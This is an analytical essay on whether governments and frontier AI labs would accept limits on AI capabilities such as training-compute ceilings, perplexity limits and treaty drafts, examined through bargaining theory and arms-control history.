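# Whether States and AI Labs Accept Limits on AI Capabilities That They See as Infringing Their Prerogatives

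## What an AI capability cap restricts and whose authority it touches

An AI capability cap is an upper limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on an input used as a proxy for capability, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Governments could set one by treaty or national law, and companies could set one by agreement among themselves. No treaty yet caps frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, but proposals have multiplied since late 2025, when tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would keep the prohibition until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial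 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty. By November 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI was proposing shared limits for the industry.

A cap would take certain decisions away from the governments and companies that now make them. They regard some of those decisions as prerogatives, meaning theirs to make whatever others prefer. A government or lab that rejects a cap may be defending a prerogative, but it may also be worried about money, a rival, or cheating. These worries need different remedies, since a payment would not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat.

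### What a cap can limit

Developers build a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, which today relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Both stages run on specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a standard laptop about 30 million years. Each step down in the exponent divides that time by ten.

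The most common proposal is a ceiling on training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute as an indirect but practical proxy for risk. Anyone can count operations the same way, and a regulator can apply the ceiling before a dangerous model exists. Tests on a finished model come later and miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

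A cap can limit the computation a developer performs or the hardware it owns. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes a cap on operations, which might allow 10²¹ FLOP a month, from a cap on hardware, which might allow five H100s (Nvidia AI chips).

But labs differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore proposed limiting perplexity (equivalently, pretraining loss), which is a closer measure of capability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Developers would commit to shared limits and cross one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including that labs measure perplexity on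 different data and that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

Kaplan (2026), responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by that index.

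Kaplan would rather rely on a mix of measures, including capability thresholds, under which a test result triggers a duty to add safeguards, get an outside review or halt. These thresholds come closest to targeting what people fear, but applying them takes judgement. Two honest people may well disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a test is alarming, even if they can agree on a count of operations. A capability threshold therefore gives more power to whoever runs the test.

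Other caps don't limit a model's size. A waiting period delays a lab's use of a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. A chip quota limits how many AI chips factories may produce or a country may buy, as the US diffusion rule of January 2025 did for most countries. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company use at most 15% of its compute for research into greater capabilities and the rest for purposes such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that imposing this cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive, self-feeding speed-up of AI research by about a year.

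Finally, a ban on a use forbids particular tasks but leaves the model and the chips in place. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the development of biological weapons and AI research itself as workloads that monitors might look for. Such a ban can be much more intrusive to enforce than a ban on training, even though it sounds milder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes a handful. A training ceiling therefore needs inspectors at a small number of very large sites, while a serious ban on a use might need them almost anywhere that has a few good chips.

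### The numbers in treaty proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of superintelligence. The agreement they propose would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

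The ceiling is below the amount of training compute developers had already used when the proposal appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using such models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on the same danger, has the same two thresholds and adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. Under that limit, a lab could keep selling its best product but could do rather little to improve it.

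Some drafts are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify a threshold. Two of the four have already been introduced, and the others are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Effect on a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
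|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Forbidden |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | Forbidden |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed with a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed with a licence |

The loosest ceiling is a thousand times the strictest, and today's frontier falls between them. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, which reports remarks by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. The figure also covers post-training, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

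A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have stopped none of those models, while one of 10²⁵ would probably have stopped some. "Less than 10²⁶" gives no lower bound, but McCandlish also said that lowering the trigger for regulation from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could bring more Claude models under the rules, which implies that some fall between the two. Anthropic recommends that change as a threshold for regulatory duties, and nobody there is proposing to forbid such models. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would rule out most of the training a frontier lab now does.

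The 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling may start to matter soon. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter under the LessWrong post, guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though an outsider's guess deserves little weight by itself. It still suggests that a government or lab that agreed to 10²⁷ today would give up a future plan, while one that agreed to 10²⁴ would give up its current business. Support for the higher ceiling is therefore very weak evidence that a government or lab would accept the lower one.

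A fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of capability requires. Barnett's *The Closing Window* collects estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁵ in about two years; at the fastest, it will take about seven months to get there. Maintaining the cap's effect therefore requires someone with the authority to keep lowering it.

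The drafts differ on who could change the cap. The If Anyone Builds It text would let the head of a new international agency change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council of fifteen states approved it, by simple majority if necessary. The United States and China would each have one vote and could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the United States and China, so neither could be outvoted. Under either draft, a state that joins accepts both the current cap and a procedure for changing it. Under majority voting, the cap could change despite that state's objection.

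The limits would cover research as well as hardware. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The sample leaves out closed labs and failed experiments, so the true requirements may be higher. But if the result is roughly right, a compute ceiling alone would not slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. This is why the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, and so govern what scientists may study as well as what companies may run.

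### What states and companies regard as their own

A cap would affect three prerogatives that states claim. One is the right not to be bound without consent. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so the Council could not impose a cap on either country against that country's will.

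A cap also touches a state's jurisdiction at home, its power to make and enforce law on its own territory. A state that joined the If Anyone Builds It treaty would keep its police and courts but would have to use them as the treaty prescribed. It would have 120 days to find every large group of AI chips in the country and move it into declared facilities that international inspectors could visit. It would also have to report larger training runs in advance, and the treaty's agency could order a pause in any run that showed worrying capabilities.

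Self-defence is the most sensitive of the three. The UN Charter recognises it as an inherent right, and a government that expects AI to determine who wins future wars can see a cap on AI as a limit on its means of defence. Barnett says states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in secret military data centres.

States with the right to refuse a treaty can still face penalties for refusing. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, "if needed", disrupting superintelligence projects among their means of enforcement. A smaller state might reasonably question how freely it could consent on those terms.

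Companies claim control of their research plans, trade secrets and release decisions. The share cap that Larsen and Dean propose would directly restrict research plans. In their worked example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Rules that require companies to hand over data can expose trade secrets. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a lab in a member country would have to submit all its training code before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Amodei himself has proposed that a regulator be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

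Secrecy looks like the most negotiable of these claims. Frontier labs usually treat pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks. Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. McCandlish reasoned similarly about Anthropic's compute figures. Both labs, however, published voluntarily and decided what to release and when, so their disclosures don't show whether they would hand the same data as readily to an inspector with a legal right to demand it.

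"Prerogative" also means something weaker for a company than for a state. A state may lawfully turn down a treaty, and no higher authority can overrule that decision. A company's freedom to plan, keep secrets and release products can be restricted by law. The treaty drafts would bind companies only through their governments. Each state would promise not to permit oversized training runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, and companies would not need to sign. A company can lobby before a law is passed, challenge its validity in court or move elsewhere, but it must obey a valid law once it is in force. It can decline only voluntary terms, such as the perplexity limits.

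Moving would help a company less than usual if countries outside the treaty could not get chips. Lobbying probably matters most. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges that it also worsens another, states' refusal to accept international verification. A company's objection can thus become its government's position in negotiations.

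### Four reasons for refusing

The simplest reason to refuse a cap is that it would cause material losses. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo benefits from AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets. A government that thinks the danger is small would expect to bear these losses and get very little in return.

Loss of position is a different worry, because it depends on what happens to a rival. Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Limits on compute would significantly reduce that lead, according to the article, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Longer delays before release might not reduce it at all, since Chinese labs would have fewer new models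 to learn from. The effect on the lead therefore depends on the kind of cap as well as its severity. The worry also depends on how large a lead people consider sufficient. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

Distrust is the fear that others will sign and then cheat. A government may be willing to accept a cap that its rival also respects, but still refuse because it cannot tell whether the rival is complying. For AI, this fear has some technical basis, since a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s is hard to find even when nobody is hiding it.

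The remaining objection is to losing the decision itself. A government may hold that no foreign council should determine what its scientists may train, even if the council would choose the same limit as the government. Writers on treaties call this a sovereignty cost; the wider term "prerogative cost" also covers companies. Research on enforcing caps has mostly left this cost out. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyse only what is technically feasible, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may constrain enforcement before technical limits do.

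An objection to a capability cap is about prerogatives if it would remain even when every economic loss was compensated, rivals accepted limits that left the balance between them unchanged, and everyone could verify compliance at all times. A government that refuses a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP but would sign under those conditions is objecting because of cost, position or distrust, even if it cites sovereignty. If it would still refuse, it is defending a prerogative. So is a lab that would not let a regulator approve its training runs even if its owners lost nothing and its competitors faced the same rule.

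The test is hard to apply. Money cannot easily compensate for a loss of position, and an equal ceiling preserves the current ranking, which suits the leader but denies the second-place country its chance to overtake. Perfect verification is also a problem because in practice it could put inspectors inside laboratories and military sites, which would itself intrude on authority. The test therefore has to assume a verification method that reveals only compliance.

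Keeping control of the decision is also useful as insurance for a government that cannot foresee what it will need from AI in ten years. No contract could compensate it for every possible future, so some of the resistance that survives the test will reflect prudence rather than principle.

Nobody can run the full experiment on a real government, but a weaker version would hold the limit fixed and change who sets it. If a government would write a ceiling of 10²⁵ into its own law but rejects the same ceiling from an international agency, and its rivals face identical terms in both cases, then neither the level of the ceiling nor the terms its rivals face can explain the refusal. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a government that simply does not want to bear the expense can also cite sovereignty.

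## How bargaining theory explains the refusal of a limit

A government deciding on a capability cap compares a world in which it and its rivals all hold back with one in which nobody does. Mutual restraint helps it by making a disaster less likely. In exchange it forgoes some economic growth, may lose position against a rival, and pays a prerogative cost because it no longer controls the decision. It should accept the cap if

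risk reduction > forgone growth + loss of position + prerogative cost.

A government that expects its rival to cheat expects a smaller reduction in risk, so distrust lowers the left-hand side of the comparison and doesn't need its own term. The same comparison works for a lab, with revenue in place of growth.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries, one ahead in AI and one behind, are discussing a ceiling on training compute. The figures here are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Each country gains 30 from restraint but loses 12 in growth. The leader also loses 8 in position because the ceiling shrinks its lead, and the follower loses 4 because it gives up its best chance of overtaking. The table varies the remaining quantities.

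| Terms of the ceiling | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict; prerogative cost 6 for each | 30 − 12 − 8 − 6 = 4 | 30 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 8 | Both accept |
| Strict; prerogative cost 13 for the leader, 5 for the follower | 30 − 12 − 8 − 13 = −3 | 30 − 12 − 4 − 5 = 9 | Leader refuses without a payment |
| Softer; prerogative cost 6 for each, benefit 27 | 27 − 12 − 8 − 6 = 1 | 27 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 5 | Both accept |
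| Softer; prerogative cost 6 for each, benefit 22 | 22 − 12 − 8 − 6 = −4 | 22 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 0 | Leader refuses |

In the second row, the leader cares much more about keeping the decision, and it refuses. But the follower gains 9, so it could offer the leader cash or a trade concession worth between 3 and 9 and leave both better off. Such an offer fails if the leader treats the decision as something it will not sell at any price, which psychologists call a sacred value. The figure of 13 is then misleading because it implies that a large enough sum would make up for the loss.

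Negotiators could instead soften the terms, for example by letting each government enforce the ceiling itself rather than answer to an international agency. Suppose this lowers the leader's prerogative cost from 13 to 6 and raises the follower's from 5 to 6, perhaps because the follower liked having an agency watch the leader. A weaker commitment probably also reduces risk by less. The leader now breaks even at a benefit of 26. If the benefit falls only to 27, both countries accept and neither has to pay the other. If it falls to 22, the leader refuses again, and the follower only breaks even, so it has no gain to pay the leader from. Softening therefore helps only if most of the safety benefit came from terms the leader didn't dislike, and nobody has a good estimate of that for any real AI proposal.

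The strict ceiling with a payment and the softer ceiling at 27 each leave 6 units for the countries to share. The leader prefers the strict ceiling if the payment is above 4 and the softer ceiling if it is below 4. The follower prefers the opposite. Both countries prefer either deal to no deal, but they could still spend years arguing over which one to adopt.

Distrust can also prevent the deal in the first row, where prerogatives are no obstacle. Suppose the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the follower will cheat, and that restraint is worthless if the follower does. The expected benefit falls from 30 to 24, and the leader's gain of 4 becomes a loss of 2.

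### Why a deal that helps both sides can fail

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they should be able to find a settlement that reflects what each would expect from war and spares them those losses. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and its opponent c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, A's share in such a deal lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

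The analogy with an AI race is imperfect. In Fearon's model, fighting always wastes something, so a bargaining range exists as long as the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe may not see a race as wasteful. If both countries in the example valued restraint at 20, with prerogative costs of 6, the leader would lose 6 by signing and the follower would lose 2. No deal could benefit both, and their refusal would need no further explanation. Fearon's argument is useful when both sides stand to gain from a cap and still fail to agree on one.

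One cause of such failures is that a state may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of the $100 could satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains by seeming strong, and sometimes by hiding its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had the better intelligence, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it. A government with a secret advance in algorithms would be in much the same position, since the most convincing way to prove the advance is to reveal it.

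A state or firm's confidence that it would win an AI race also affects whether it wants a cap. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that a state or firm that cannot tell whether it would win will favour limits on the race. As it becomes more confident, it may want fewer limits, or prefer ones that keep newcomers out. A cap would be least likely if two rivals were both confident of winning, even though at least one of them would have to be wrong.

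Fearon's other main cause is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. The declining state may then choose to fight now. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it would later have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

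The problem is especially bad when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. AI capability is also a source of power. A leader that accepts a ceiling may let the follower catch up, and the follower cannot credibly promise not to use its stronger position to demand more in the next negotiation. A cash payment from the follower doesn't remove this worry. Accepting a lower ceiling or fewer chips for itself might work better, much as rising powers in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

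Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the commitment problem to talks between Washington and Beijing and proposes a way to reduce it. Instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit, the two would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on what each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. This should make signing easier, because a government gives up little at first. But it postpones the hardest moment until the signs appear, when the country in the lead may have the most to lose by slowing down and will have to keep a promise that seemed to require little sacrifice when it was made.

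Fearon considers a third possible cause, that some issues cannot be divided. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian war, two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but nobody seems to have suggested it because it would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Fearon finds indivisibility less convincing than the other two causes, since states can usually pay each other, link issues or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that apparent indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

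The level of an AI cap is a number, so negotiators can split the difference. Treaty drafters have also found a way to divide authority over the cap, though that looks harder. The If Anyone Builds It draft, for example, divides it between an agency head and a council. If a government insists that this authority cannot be shared, Fearon's analysis suggests looking for the reason in its domestic politics.

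### The need for approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two boards. Leaders bargain with each other on one board, and each must get the result approved at home on the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a leader's win-set. A deal must be in both countries' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

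Approval can mean a formal vote, such as the two-thirds of the US Senate that a treaty needs, but any group whose cooperation a government needs can in effect refuse to ratify. In 1930, under the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution, the military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. China's leaders presumably have a win-set too, even without an elected legislature. In the United States, frontier labs are among the groups that could obstruct a cap, and Putnam's account suggests that they would take a hard line, because the group with the most at stake in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. During the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Department of the Interior about mining the seabed. If each group sets the national position on its own issue, the resulting package is almost sure to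 be unacceptable to other countries.

A small win-set can help a negotiator, however. A negotiator who could get many different deals accepted at home is easy to press for concessions, while one who can say "I could never get it accepted at home" has a reason to refuse. In the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to the Panamanian leader Omar Torrijos that further concessions would endanger ratification.

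In the second row of the worked example, the leader needs a payment of only 3 to break even. If it persuades the follower that its legislature will reject anything below 8, it may get 8, because the follower still gains 1. If it claims to need 10, there is no deal. A leader can therefore gain by exaggerating resistance at home, but it doesn't know at what point the follower will refuse. Thomas Schelling, who made the argument about tied hands almost thirty years before Putnam, warned of this risk of deadlock.

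Domestic opinion also makes promises less reliable. A leader may sincerely agree to a cap and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A leader may also break a promise on purpose and blame parliament, and the other side often struggles to tell which has happened.

A leader's win-set, the range of deals that would win approval at home, depends partly on what people think will happen without a deal. The less they expect to suffer, the smaller the win-set. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Publicity about a deal can shrink the win-set further by drawing in groups that worry less about failing to reach one.

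Disagreement at home can widen the range of international agreements that a country's legislature would ratify. Putnam's arithmetic for this also applies to AI. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a compute ceiling, another 45% would accept only a waiting period between models, and 10% would accept either. Each measure would then beat having no agreement by 55% to 45%, so the negotiators could sign whichever one the other country prefers. If 90% would accept only the ceiling, the negotiators could sign only that.

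*The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, argues that dovish presidents can get around these constraints by making deals with other elites. A concession that a leader calls impossible may therefore be possible if the leader gives other elites something in return.

### Why a lasting limit is harder to agree

The usual remedy for cheating is a lasting relationship, because states that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose from retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but argues that the same expectation makes agreement harder to reach.

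The model has two stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one, and each holds out until one of them gives way. While they hold out, they go without the benefits of cooperation. In the second stage, the chosen deal takes effect, and each state can gain for a while by cheating, until the other notices and stops cooperating. The deal is easier to enforce if states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating and would lose a lot if cooperation broke down.

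But a state that cares about the future also has more reason to hold out in the first stage. It will enjoy the better deal for longer, and a year's delay looks like a smaller price to pay. Let x and y be the yearly values of the better and the worse deal to one of the states (the other gets 1 − x or 1 − y), c₁ and c₂ the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives way at once, the average wait is

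(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

The less leaders discount the future, the longer they take to agree, and the wait can grow without limit. In Fearon's numerical example, getting the better deal is worth 20% more than settling for the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. Halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average wait from one year to two and cuts that chance to about 39%.

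This result depends on there being only two possible deals. When states can propose compromises, as they could with a FLOP threshold, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long standoffs in which tough parties wait to show that they are tough. In a model where one side expects to grow stronger, Tingley reaches the related conclusion that a higher chance of continued interaction makes war more likely.

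Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive but loose. States quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets, but they can take decades to settle border disputes, where an agreement should last indefinitely. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In such cases the parties seem to have worried more about who would back down than about who would cheat.

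The early Cold War fits the pattern too. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not indefinitely match American military output, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the arms race costly but expected the Soviets to give way first. An American official confident in the country's lead in AI chips could reason the same way today, and a Chinese official who expects to close the gap also has a reason to wait.

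When governments expect an AI cap to last for decades, they have reason to fight over every clause, especially the procedure for changing the threshold. They have less reason to fight over a temporary cap, or one they can easily leave, but they also have less future cooperation to lose if they cheat.

Fearon also argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect nobody could enforce. They will tend instead to issue vague statements, talk about monitoring, or not talk at all. A lack of hard bargaining over AI caps is therefore poor evidence that governments dislike the idea, since they may only doubt that a cap could be enforced.

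### Telling a sincere objection from a bargaining position

A government that says it will never let foreigners decide what its scientists may train may mean it or may be asking for a better offer. Fearon's 1995 model shows why a rival cannot tell which from the statement alone. In the model, one state announces which interests it considers vital, and its rival then decides how much to demand. If the rival demanded less whenever the state called an interest vital, the state would call every interest vital. The rival knows this, so the announcement does not change what it demands.

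Sincere statements lose credibility along with insincere ones. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant the warning, but Germany discounted it because a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing.

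Support for limits raises the same difficulty. After a closed meeting with developers and safety researchers from frontier labs, Wagman believed their concern was genuine, but thought it fair to ask whether calls to slow the race also served the interests of the companies leading it.

Behaviour is informative when it requires a greater sacrifice than a bluffer would accept. Long resistance seems to qualify, since holding out means forgoing the benefits of a deal, but an observer can learn only part of what they need to know from it. In Fearon's 1998 model, the states that hold out longest are those that suffer least without an agreement. A government might suffer less because it values its authority, thinks AI is safe, or expects to win the race.

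A better test is to offer a choice between money and control. In the worked example, suppose the follower can't tell whether the leader's prerogative cost under the strict ceiling is 13 or 6. It offers two deals: the strict ceiling plus a payment of 3, or the softer ceiling with a benefit of 27 and no payment. A leader whose cost is 13 gets nothing from the first and 1 from the second, so it takes the softer ceiling. A leader whose cost is 6 gets 7 from the first and only 1 from the second (assuming the softer form does nothing for it), so it takes the payment. The follower comes out ahead either way. Real negotiators know these values less precisely, but they can still use the principle. A government that turns down generous compensation but accepts the same ceiling once it controls enforcement is behaving as if it cares about control.

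Negotiators can also test a government's objection by removing its stated cause and seeing whether the government still objects. In the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors for fear that they would spy. Once satellites could be used to count missiles, it accepted the limits in SALT I, the arms control agreements of 1972. It had objected at least partly to the inspectors, though its concern was more about secrecy than the right to decide. Some American officers also objected to SALT I, saying that nobody could monitor it properly. Fearon judges that such objections often hid a dislike of the terms, in which case better monitoring would not have satisfied the officers.

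Timing is weaker evidence of whether a refusal is a bluff. A party that suddenly concedes just before a credible deadline, as governments did in the Kennedy Round, was probably bluffing, at least about the point it conceded. Continued refusal at the deadline is less informative, because a bluff can turn into a real commitment. A leader who tells voters that national control of AI is non-negotiable may start out bluffing and then find that backing down would mean losing an election.

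### The argument that AI has no military substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer an explanation of refusal that depends little on prerogatives. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds for AI, a great power will reject a serious cap, whoever sets it and however respectful its form, because it cannot replace what it would give up. In the worked example, the loss of position would then be far larger than 8. If it were 20, the leader would be 2 units short even before counting any loss of prerogative, so softening the form could not win it over.

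Three treaties seem to contradict the claim. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closest, because it bans development as well as production and stockpiling. But biological weapons can harm the side that uses them, and the major powers had nuclear weapons, which they considered a better deterrent. The convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in space, but it restricts deployment, not development, and few planners then saw much military use in such weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences when they would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

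These answers are fairly convincing, but other treaties are harder tests of the claim. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted the testing of nuclear weapons, which certainly had no substitute. But it left underground tests legal, so the superpowers could continue development by that method. In six years of talks on a comprehensive ban, the parties had failed to agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow and how inspectors would conduct them. This case supports the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues more than it weakens it.

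SALT I and the later START treaties are harder to reconcile with this claim, since they limited nuclear missiles and warheads themselves. Discussing START, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little. The treaties also capped how many weapons a state could deploy, rather than what it could invent. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim, since major powers evidently will limit a weapon they cannot replace when having more of it no longer helps much. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether the next increase in capability would still bring a large military advantage, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody yet knows.

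The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is another hard case. It capped the fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan when no other weapon could do a fleet's job. It shows that great powers have accepted limits on something central to their security, but it does not refute a claim about developing new technology, because it mostly limited the numbers and sizes of familiar kinds of ship.

The claim therefore holds as Emery-Xu and colleagues word it, but largely because "ready substitute" is a flexible term. An analyst who knows that a state signed a treaty can usually find something the state had as a fallback. Few technologies have also been as important as nuclear weapons, and the early failure to restrict those has other possible explanations. Dulles expected better terms later, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. Inspections can endanger security, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note,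 citing the political scientists Coe and Vaynman.

The two explanations make different predictions. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into member states. If prerogatives were the main obstacle, great powers should resist such intrusive rules even for weapons they can do without, so their membership favours the no-substitute explanation. If a government wrote a limit on AI capabilities into its own law but rejected the same limit from an international body, that would favour the prerogatives explanation.

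Unlike most weapons, AI may also threaten the state that builds it. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from losing control of its systems, and a government that took this danger seriously would value restraint much more. With restraint valued at 50 instead of 30, the leader in the example would accept the strict ceiling and still gain 5, even with losses of 20 in position and 13 in prerogative. The nearest precedent is probably the Biological Weapons Convention, since biological weapons seemed dispensable partly because they endangered a state's own side. The Soviet Union still violated that convention after signing it.

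## How governments have responded to proposed limits on AI

No government has yet had to accept or reject a cap on AI capabilities. During 2026, however, governments took positions on several weaker proposals, and their responses are the best available evidence of how they would treat a strong one. The United States and China agreed to proposals that required few concessions and left each in charge of its own AI development. Neither has accepted anything that would slow its labs.

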